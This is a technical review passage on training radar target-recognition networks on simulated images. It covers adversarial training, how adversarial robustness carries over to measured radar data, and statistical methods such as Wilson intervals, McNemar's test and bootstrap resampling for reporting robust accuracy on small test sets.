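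Researchers use adversarial training on simulated images for two purposes. It may raise standard accuracy on measured images by making the network less sensitive to the simulator's errors. It may also produce robust accuracy that carries over to measured images. Higher standard accuracy is not evidence of robust accuracy, because the simulator's errors, unlike an opponent's perturbations, are not chosen to fool the network.

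### Gains in standard accuracy

In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on the measured ones. Camus and colleagues repeated the experiment under two harder conditions. In one, they undid the alignment of SAMPLE's measured images and added MSTAR images of other T-72s and BMP-2s. In the other, they trained on MOCEM images and tested on the larger MSTAR test set. In both, they randomly shifted the training images by up to five pixels. The table gives standard accuracy on measured images.

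| Training method | SAMPLE | SAMPLE, unaligned and with other vehicles | MOCEM to MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.84% | 38.53% | 43.06% |
| Adversarial training | 76.78% | 47.81% | 54.48% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.28% | 56.26% | 30.01% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.09% | 54.84% | 31.42% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.50% | 66.06% | 36.94% |

Adversarial training alone added 9 to 13 points in every test. Combining random image noise with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gained 24 points on SAMPLE but lost 13 on the MOCEM images. Choosing the method that did best on SAMPLE would therefore have given worse results than ordinary training once the 3D models no longer matched the vehicles.

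Camus and colleagues then combined adversarial training with domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions widely in the hope that the measured ones will fall within the range. In each epoch, they gave every image a new resolution, background brightness and texture, noise level and position. They also deleted half of the brightest points on the vehicle. For adversarial training, they used a single gradient step with an ℓ2 budget of 2, which worked better than the 50 steps of PGD in the 2021 study.

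The full method reached 75.34%. Each row of the next table leaves out one more part of the method than the row above it.

| Part removed | Standard accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| None | 75.34% |
| Averaging over shifted copies of each test image | 74.24% |
| Averaging over ten networks | 73.36% |
| Larger network design | 66.70% |
| Adversarial training | 50.48% |
| Domain randomization | 25.53% to 43.06% |
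| Random shifts | 19.26% to 23.52% |

Adversarial training accounts for 16 points. Domain randomization adds 7 points over a correct guess of the background brightness and 25 over a guess that is much too dark. Camus and colleagues do not describe a separate set of measured images for choosing settings such as the type of attack. If they compared settings on the test images, 75% is somewhat too high.

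Accuracy also varied widely between vehicles, which an average does not show. The full method recognized 96% of the images of the 2S1 howitzer but only 48% of those of the BRDM-2 scout car. Without measured images, a developer would not know which vehicles the classifier confuses. Nor could a developer predict poor accuracy on measured images from how well training converged, since all of the 2021 methods converged well on the MOCEM images, including those that scored about 20% on measured ones.

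### Simulated images against measured images of another tank

The larger standard MSTAR experiment includes three T-72s and three BMP-2s. Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images of all ten vehicle types, but with only one T-72 and one BMP-2. They then tested it on the same vehicles and on the other T-72s and BMP-2s, a comparison that matters for rare vehicles.

| Test | T-72 | BMP-2 |
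|---|---|---|
| Measured training images, same vehicle in the test | 93.44% | 80.45% |
| Measured training images, different vehicle in the test | 71.59% | 67.65% |
| Simulated training images, all three vehicles in the test | 77.22% | 80.16% |

Training on images computed from an inexact 3D model thus worked better than training on measured images of a different tank. But the comparison is biased toward simulation, because the network trained on measured images used an older design from 2015, without adversarial training or domain randomization. With those additions, training on measured images might have worked better.

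Increasing the number of simulated training images from 386 to 2,215 also raised accuracy from 64.08% to 78.82% in a test with five vehicle types and a limited range of headings. The additional images showed new headings and depression angles, which a simulator can supply in any number, but all of them repeated the errors in the 3D models.

Later work has reduced the effect of simulator errors. Camus, Houssay and colleagues gave two simulators, Salsa and MOCEM, the same 3D models, trained on the output of both, and reached almost 88% accuracy. They expected the two simulators' errors to partly cancel out. Errors in the 3D models would remain, since both simulators use them.

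Another approach uses a generative network to make simulated images look more like measured ones. Two studies that Camus and colleagues cite reached almost 95% accuracy this way, but the network must be trained on measured images. One of the studies also showed that the network could not improve images of vehicle types missing from its training set, so it would not help with a vehicle that nobody has measured.

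### Searching for the worst conditions

Domain randomization draws conditions at random, as does *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), another method that trains only on simulated radar images. Random draws may rarely hit the combinations that cause errors. Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024), in *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, instead search for difficult backgrounds and sensor conditions during training. In the notation of adversarial training, the idea is roughly

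min over θ of E [ max over s in S of L(θ, R(v, s), y) ]

where v is the simulated vehicle, S is the set of plausible conditions, and R(v, s) is its image under conditions s. The maximization ranges over a few physical quantities, such as background brightness and noise, rather than over every pixel.

This reduces the computation needed for the search and keeps the images realistic. By itself, though, it does not protect against pixel changes that no background or sensor setting would produce. Clark and colleagues test on measured images, but they study how the choice of augmentation affects recognition, so "robust" in their title means robust to changes in conditions.

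Errors in the vehicle's shape are harder to include in such a search, because the simulator must recalculate the echoes for each new shape. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors with SLICY, a test object in MSTAR built from simple reflectors. The researchers moved the corners of its 3D mesh by random amounts, simulated new images and measured the effect on recognition. They also varied the proportions of measured and simulated training images and tested added noise and dropout.

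SLICY is well suited to this because its shape is known and researchers can trace an error to a particular reflector. A tank model has far more parts that can be wrong, and its errors are often systematic, such as a missing barrel or a turned turret, rather than random displacements of every corner. The study also does not cover adversarial attacks.

### Robustness measured only in simulation

In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2018 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues measured resistance to attack. They simulated 715 objects in four classes (cones, cylinders, cylinders with a dome, and hourglass shapes) and made 1,000 radar images of each object. For adversarial training, they perturbed the radar signal before the computer turned it into an image, because an opponent outside the system could more plausibly influence the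 signal than the finished pixels.

Robustness here is the average ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changed the model's answer, divided by the length of the image. Adversarial training raised it from 2.01% to 2.13%, while standard accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. Both robustness figures have a stated uncertainty of 0.11 points, so the gain of 0.12 points is barely distinguishable from chance. Adding a loss that gives similar objects similar features raised robustness to 2.24%, but with an uncertainty of 0.26 points.

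The gain may be small because the training perturbation was very small, or because training perturbed the signal while the test perturbed the image. Every training and test image came from the same simulator, so the experiment could not show whether the network resists perturbations of a measured image, where the vehicle has parts that the 3D model lacks. Goodwin and colleagues planned to use MSTAR in later work.

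No published study appears to have trained a network robustly on simulated vehicle images and then attacked it on measured ones.

### What the simulator's errors do to a robust margin

Robustness could fail on measured images even if standard accuracy holds up. Suppose a classifier's lead for "T-72" over "BMP-2" depends on 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.05. On a simulated T-72 image the lead is 2.0. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 can lower the lead by 1,000 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 1.6, so the image is still classified as "T-72". If the lead on a measured image were only 1.0, the classifier would still be correct without the attack, but the same attack could change its output to "BMP-2".

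The measured image of the same view has different speckle and noise. If these differences change a typical pixel by 30 brightness levels, the changes mostly cancel out and move the lead by about 0.2. A fuel barrel missing from the 3D model can matter more. If it changes 20 pixels by 200 levels each, all in the harmful direction, the lead drops by about 0.8.

| Image | Lead without an attack | Lead at 8/255 | Largest budget it withstands |
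|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 2.0 | 0.4 | about 10/255 |
| Measured, with the fuel barrel | 1.2 | below 0 | about 6/255 |

The classifier labels both unaltered images correctly, so standard accuracy is the same. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100% on the simulated image and 0% on the measured one, because the simulator's error reduced the margin the network needed to withstand the attack.

Training with a larger budget, such as 12/255, could leave room for the simulator's errors, but it would probably lower standard accuracy, and the developer would have to guess how much room to leave. In deep networks, adversarial training limits how fast the scores change near the training images, but the scores may change faster near a measured image that is far from all the training images. The same attack could then lower the lead by more than 1.6.

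Domain randomization might help with this by making training images more like the measured ones. It raised standard accuracy by 7 to 25 points, which is consistent with that explanation, but standard accuracy doesn't measure how sharply the scores change around measured images.

### Weaknesses that the two kinds of network share

Attacks provide some indirect evidence. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) computed perturbations using only SAMPLE's simulated images and a network trained on them. They added each perturbation to the matching measured image and tested eleven networks trained on measured images. The table gives the average share of perturbed images that these networks misclassified at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

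| Source of the perturbation | PGD | Best of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on simulated images | 24.97% | 42.50% |
| Network trained on measured images | 51.87% | 79.53% |

Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 0.2% of the images. Networks trained on simulated images and those trained on measured images are therefore vulnerable to some of the same perturbations, although perturbations based on measured images work about twice as well. Peng and colleagues raised the PGD figure from 25% to 47% by adjusting the network that produced the perturbations, still without using measured images. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) reports further improvement. Keeping measured training images secret is thus only a partial defense against an opponent who can simulate its own vehicles.

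These rates are limited evidence. The perturbation budget is twice the usual 8/255, none of the eleven networks had adversarial training, and Peng and colleagues attacked the networks on the same measured images used to train them. SAMPLE's matched 3D models and aligned images probably also made the perturbations carry over better than 3D models from the internet would.

The shared weaknesses suggest that adversarial training on simulated images would remove some weaknesses on measured images, but it might not remove all of them. An opponent needs only one perturbation that works, and can look for it in details that the simulator leaves out and the training therefore didn't cover.

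Peng and colleagues also found that a network's standard accuracy on measured images is a poor predictor of how often perturbations computed on it fool other networks. Adding noise during training raised the accuracy of a network trained on simulated images from 66% to 91%, but its perturbations then fooled the other networks 18% of the time instead of 25%. One of the adjusted versions had only 47% accuracy on measured images, yet its perturbations succeeded 45% of the time. So gains in standard accuracy from better simulation do not predict how much robustness will carry over.

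### A paired test with SAMPLE

Researchers could test robustness on measured images directly, because each simulated image in SAMPLE has a measured partner with the same vehicle, heading and depression angle:

1. Train a network adversarially on the simulated training images, and choose the checkpoint using simulated images only.
2. For each of the 539 test pairs, attack the network directly on the simulated image and, separately, on the measured one, with AutoAttack at the same budget.
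3. Keep the pairs in which the network names both unaltered images correctly.
4. Among those, count how often the simulated image withstands the attack and the measured one does not, and how often the reverse happens.

Suppose the network correctly classifies both unaltered images in 400 pairs. If the attack then fails on 300 of the simulated images but only 180 of the measured ones, the simulator's errors have reduced robustness by 30 percentage points, in addition to any loss of standard accuracy. Difficult views can't explain the difference, because both images in a pair show the same view. Finding the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image would also show how much of the margin is lost, as in the fuel-barrel example.

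Training a network without adversarial examples on the same simulated images would show how much adversarial training contributes to the result. Training one adversarially on the measured counterparts would show how much robustness SAMPLE's few images allow. Adding 5, 10 or 20 measured images per class to the simulated set would show how many labelled measured images the simulated ones replace.

SAMPLE is a favorable case, with accurate 3D models, aligned images and a narrow range of headings. If robustness doesn't carry over from simulated to measured images there, it is unlikely to carry over for a foreign tank modeled from a few photographs. If it does, the researchers could repeat the attack with the original, unaligned measured images, and then on MSTAR with networks trained on MOCEM or Salsa images. Those sets have no exact pairs of simulated and measured images, but they include T-72s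 that differ from the 3D model.

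## How precisely small test sets measure robust accuracy

SAMPLE's 539 test pairs could reveal a 30-point difference in robustness between simulated and measured images, but a difference of 2 or 3 points might be due to chance. Robust accuracy measured on a test set is an estimate. A classifier that withstands an attack on 120 of 200 images scores 60%, but its accuracy under that attack on all images of the same kind could plausibly be from 53% to 67%. If the 200 images all show one vehicle, the range for other vehicles of that type is much wider.

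Research papers rarely give such ranges. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions*, Kerekes (2008) noted that studies of target detection in radar and hyperspectral images (which record many wavelengths of light) nearly always report precise values. In 2023, Fein-Ashley and colleagues compared five radar classifiers on MSTAR and gave each accuracy to two decimal places, without a range.

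### Intervals for a single score

Suppose a classifier withstands an attack on 12 of 20 test images. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that would, over many repeated tests, contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. The textbook method assumes that the score p̂ varies around the true accuracy in a bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

This gives 39% to 81% for 12 out of 20, and 100% to 100% for 20 out of 20, even though 20 images can't prove that the classifier never fails.

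The textbook 95% interval can also miss the true accuracy more than 5% of the time when scores are less extreme. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper on testing language models, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions per test, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Adding data can even make the interval less reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true accuracy of 50%, the interval contains that value 95.1% of the time with 17 trials but only 91.9% with 40.

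Timothy Ross, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, raised the same problem for military classifiers. In *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (2001), he warned that the usual intervals are inaccurate for the small samples and extreme scores common in target recognition. In *Accurate confidence intervals for binomial proportion and Poisson rate estimation* (2003), he wrote that samples are often smaller than 100 and occasionally about six. He recommended the textbook method only for samples larger than 600 with scores between 20% and 80%.

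For small tests, Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues both recommend the Wilson interval. With X correct answers out of n, and z = 1.96, it is

( X + z²/2 ± z · √( n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

For 12 correct out of 20, the interval is (13.92 ± 4.70) / 23.84, or 39% to 78%. It contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. The standard error is calculated from each possible true accuracy rather than the score, so the interval still has some width when the score is 100%.

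The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities and runs from 36% to 81%. Its limits are set so that a classifier with 36% accuracy would get 12 or more of the 20 images right only 2.5% of the time, and one with 81% accuracy would get 12 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Such intervals contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time and usually more often, so they are wider than necessary. Ross estimates that the Clopper-Pearson method needs about 10% more samples than his own for an interval of the same width.

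| Images that withstood the attack | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% | 36% to 81% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 74% | 46% to 72% | 45% to 74% |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | 53% to 67% | 53% to 67% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 57% to 63% | 57% to 63% |

With about 200 or more images, the method used to calculate the interval matters little unless the score is close to 0% or 100%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many images.

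If a classifier's true failure rate under attack is f, the chance of no failures in n independent test images is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a classifier that withstands the attack on all 200 test images could still fail on about 1.5% of new ones. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 images without a failure.

### Comparing two classifiers

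Suppose classifier A has a true robust accuracy of 60% and classifier B has 65%. If an evaluator tests each on its own 200 images, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 4.8 points, almost as large as the difference itself. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect that B is better only about 18% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each classifier needs

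n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.65 · 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

images, or about 1,500. No class in the common MSTAR test has more than 274.

Testing both classifiers on the same images can reduce this number. McNemar's test uses only the images that exactly one classifier gets right, because the rest don't show which is better. Suppose that on 200 shared images, both classifiers withstand the attack on 110 and both fail on 60. Only A succeeds on another 10, and only B on the remaining 20, so the scores are again 60% and 65%.

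If the classifiers were equally robust, each of the 30 disagreements would be as likely to favor A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen by chance about 10% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that B is better. The same scores on separate test sets would be even weaker evidence, because chance would produce a difference this large about 30% of the time.

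The fewer the disagreements, the fewer images the paired test needs to detect a 5-point difference:

| Share of images on which A and B disagree | Shared images needed |
|---|---|
| 47% (results unrelated) | about 1,470 |
| 25% | about 780 |
| 15% | about 470 |
| 9% | about 280 |

Two networks with similar designs and training sets will probably fail on many of the same difficult views, so the lower rows are more realistic. Even in the top row, using one test set for both networks halves the number of images the evaluator has to label. To measure robust accuracy, the evaluator should share only the unaltered images between the two classifiers and attack each classifier directly.

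### Radar results with intervals added

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, by Xu and colleagues, includes a comparison of defenses on only 86 ship images. Under PGD at 8/255, their pretraining method, UACL, classified 56 images correctly (65.12%), compared with 52 (60.47%) for adversarial training. The table adds Wilson intervals to this result and to two from MSTAR, treating every image as independent.

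| Test | Method | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, PGD | Adversarial training | 52 of 86 | 60.47% | 50% to 70% |
| Ships, PGD | UACL | 56 of 86 | 65.12% | 55% to 74% |
| MSTAR, PGD | TRADES | about 1,961 of 2,425 | 80.87% | 79% to 82% |
| MSTAR, PGD | UACL | about 1,962 of 2,425 | 80.92% | 79% to 82% |
| MSTAR, Auto-PGD | TRADES | 1,988 of 2,425 | 81.98% | 80% to 83% |
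| MSTAR, Auto-PGD | UACL | 1,851 of 2,425 | 76.33% | 75% to 78% |

The ship result could not be significant even under a paired test. In the best case for UACL, it got every ship right that adversarial training did, plus four more. If the two methods were equally accurate, all four differences would favor the same method 12.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a true difference of this size with separate test sets would take about 1,700 ships per method.

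UACL's lead of 0.05 points over TRADES on MSTAR, which Xu and colleagues describe as an improvement in robust accuracy, amounts to about one image. Under Auto-PGD, the form of PGD that AutoAttack uses, TRADES classified 137 more images correctly than UACL. That difference is too large to be sampling error if the images are independent, although none of these scores comes from an attack on the defended network itself.

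The top two scores for standard accuracy are also close. Fein-Ashley and colleagues tested five classifiers on the same 2,425 MSTAR images. The best scored 99.09% (22 errors) and the runner-up 98.64% (33 errors). Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many errors the two share, which can't be determined from the accuracies alone. If the runner-up made the same 22 errors plus 11 more, chance is a poor explanation, since 11 coin flips all agree only once in about 1,000 tries. If the two had no errors in common, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time.

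### When the test images show the same vehicle

The calculations so far treat the images as independent. Ross writes that a purely statistical interval requires a test sample that is random, drawn from a representative population, and well separated from the training data. He adds that evaluators rarely meet any of these conditions. The common MSTAR test meets none of them, because it uses successive images of a single vehicle of each type, and the training images show that same vehicle.

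Let ρ be the correlation between the results (right or wrong) on two images of the same vehicle. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the classifier gets either all of a vehicle's images right or all of them wrong. With m images of each vehicle, the variance of the score is larger than for independent images by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 195 images of one vehicle and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 194 × 0.1 = 20.4, so the images carry as much information about the vehicle type as 195/20.4, or about 10, independent ones. A thousand images of it would still count as about 10, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. A score of 60% on the 195 images has an interval of roughly 31% to 84%, instead of the 53% to 67% it would have if the images were independent.

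At an average accuracy of 60%, a correlation ρ of 0.1 means that accuracy on individual vehicles has a standard deviation of about 15 points. No study appears to have measured ρ for robust accuracy on military vehicles. A value of 0.1 is plausible, since the network that Camus and colleagues trained on measured images had a standard accuracy of 93% on the T-72 in its training set and 72% in the test with other T-72s.

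A test with one vehicle can't reveal ρ. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a common correction for related questions, which works for vehicles too:

SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/N + (1/N²) · Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂)

Here N is the number of images, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different images of the same vehicle. If results on the same vehicle tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. With only one vehicle, however, the second term exactly cancels the first, and the standard error is zero. The interval then has zero width, although uncertainty is greatest in this case because the data contain no information about how vehicles differ.

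Images at neighboring headings are not independent, even if the question is only how well a classifier recognizes this one tank. If the 195 images form groups of five neighbors with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the design effect is 4.2, and they are equivalent to about 46 independent images.

### Resampling by vehicle

An evaluator who has several vehicles of a type can estimate the uncertainty directly. Suppose a classifier is trained on one of MSTAR's eleven T-72s, then tested under the same attack on 200 images of each of the other ten. Its robust accuracies on the ten tanks are 35%, 42%, 50%, 55%, 58%, 62%, 66%, 70%, 78% and 84%, averaging 60%.

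The bootstrap estimates how much that average would vary with a different sample of tanks:

1. Draw ten tanks at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Average the accuracy over all images of the drawn tanks.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The remaining range is the interval.

In this example, the interval is about 51% to 69%. Resampling the 2,000 images individually would give about 58% to 62%, because nearly every resample would contain about 200 images of each tank. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator draws the same tanks for both in each resample and records the difference in accuracy.

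Ten tanks are still a small sample, and bootstrap intervals from small samples were too narrow in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. An interval based on Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of tanks, runs from 49% to 71%. With three tanks, as in the larger MSTAR experiment, the bootstrap can draw only ten distinct combinations, so it is of little use.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction formula's intervals also contained the true value too rarely in small tests with related questions. They favor a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy. Applied to vehicles, the model estimates the overall accuracy and the variation between vehicles together. With only one or two vehicles, though, the estimated variation would depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

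It is therefore better to test on more vehicles than on more images of each. At ρ = 0.1 and an accuracy of 60%, the standard errors are:

| Vehicles | Images of each | Total images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 4.2 |

Some radar results are clear even if the test images are not independent. When Xu and colleagues cut the number of labels to a tenth, the standard accuracy of their adversarially trained network fell by 43 points. Even if the 2,425 test images carry only as much information as about 100 independent ones, the uncertainty in that drop is about 12 points.

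### Errors that the interval leaves out

A larger test set narrows the confidence interval but does not correct bias, such as the inflated score from a weak attack. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, sampling error is about 1 point either way, but the network from Mądry and colleagues scored about 10 points higher under a single-step attack than under twenty steps of PGD.

On the MSTAR radar dataset, ACL, one of the pretraining methods that Xu and colleagues tested, scored 74.43% under PGD but 59.98% under Auto-PGD. That drop is about eight times the margin of error for 2,425 independent images. An evaluator can reduce this bias by running AutoAttack directly on the tested network, and should publish the budget, the list of attacks and the number of steps with the score.

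Choosing a checkpoint on the test images also inflates the score. Rice and colleagues found an effect of only 0.2 points, but they had 10,000 test images. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints that all have a true robust accuracy of 60%, tests them on the same 200 images and reports the best score. If the scores varied independently, the best would average about 66%. But scores on the same images are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.8, the best would average about 63%. Picking a learning rate or a defense by its test score inflates the result in the same way. Developers can avoid this by choosing on validation images, preferably of other vehicles, and using the test set only once.

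For the same reason, the lowest of several class scores tends to understate that class's true accuracy. If a classifier has a true robust accuracy of 60% on each of ten vehicle types and the test has 20 independent images per type, the lowest of the ten scores averages 43%. With 200 images per type, it averages about 55%. An evaluator can check whether the classifier is really weak on one vehicle by testing that vehicle again on new images. If there are none, the evaluator can use a 99.5% confidence interval for each of the ten types, which keeps the chance that any interval misses its true value to about 5% or less. For 9 correct out of 20, that interval is 20% to 73%, so the vehicle may be no harder than the others.

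Robust accuracy can also vary with the random seed used in training, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Xu and colleagues report a margin for each score, presumably the spread between repeated runs. For the defended networks under PGD at 8/255, this margin is 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on MSTAR and 3.5 to 5.8 points on the ships, where 5.8 points is five images.

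Suppose five networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds score 57%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 63% on the same 200 images. The variation between seeds gives their average a standard error of 1 point. Averaging doesn't reduce the 3.5-point standard error from the choice of test images, because all five networks were tested on the same ones. A comparison of training methods should include several seeds and, when labels are scarce, several random draws of the training images. For a military that will deploy one particular network, that network's score matters more than the average.

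### What a test report needs

Even an accurate interval applies only to conditions like those in the test. Researchers divide MSTAR tests into standard operating conditions, where the training and test images are similar, and extended ones, where they differ in ways such as depression angle or vehicle version. Pierson and Ross (2000) wrote in *Atomatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory* that a target-recognition system can face an enormous range of situations, which makes its performance in practice extraordinarily hard to estimate. Ross therefore treats the statistical interval as a lower bound on the total uncertainty when the test images are not representative.

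A separate score for each operating condition is more useful than an average. If a classifier's robust accuracy is 80% under standard conditions and 40% under extended ones, its average on a test with equal numbers of images from each is 60%. The same classifier would score 44% in a place where nine out of ten vehicles appear under extended conditions.

For the ten T-72s, a complete entry might look like this:

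| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score and interval | 60%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 71% |
| Test data | 10 tanks absent from training, 200 images of each |
| Basis of the interval | Differences between tanks, not between images |
| Attack | AutoAttack at 8/255, run on the tested network |
| Choice of checkpoint | Made on a separate set of vehicles |
| Training runs | 5 seeds, with scores from 57% to 63% |
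| Operating conditions | Same sensor and scene as in training, depression angle 2° lower |

The evaluator should also publish a file that lists, for each test image, the vehicle's serial number, the heading and whether each network withstood the attack. Other researchers could then run McNemar's test or resample by vehicle, even if the images stay secret.
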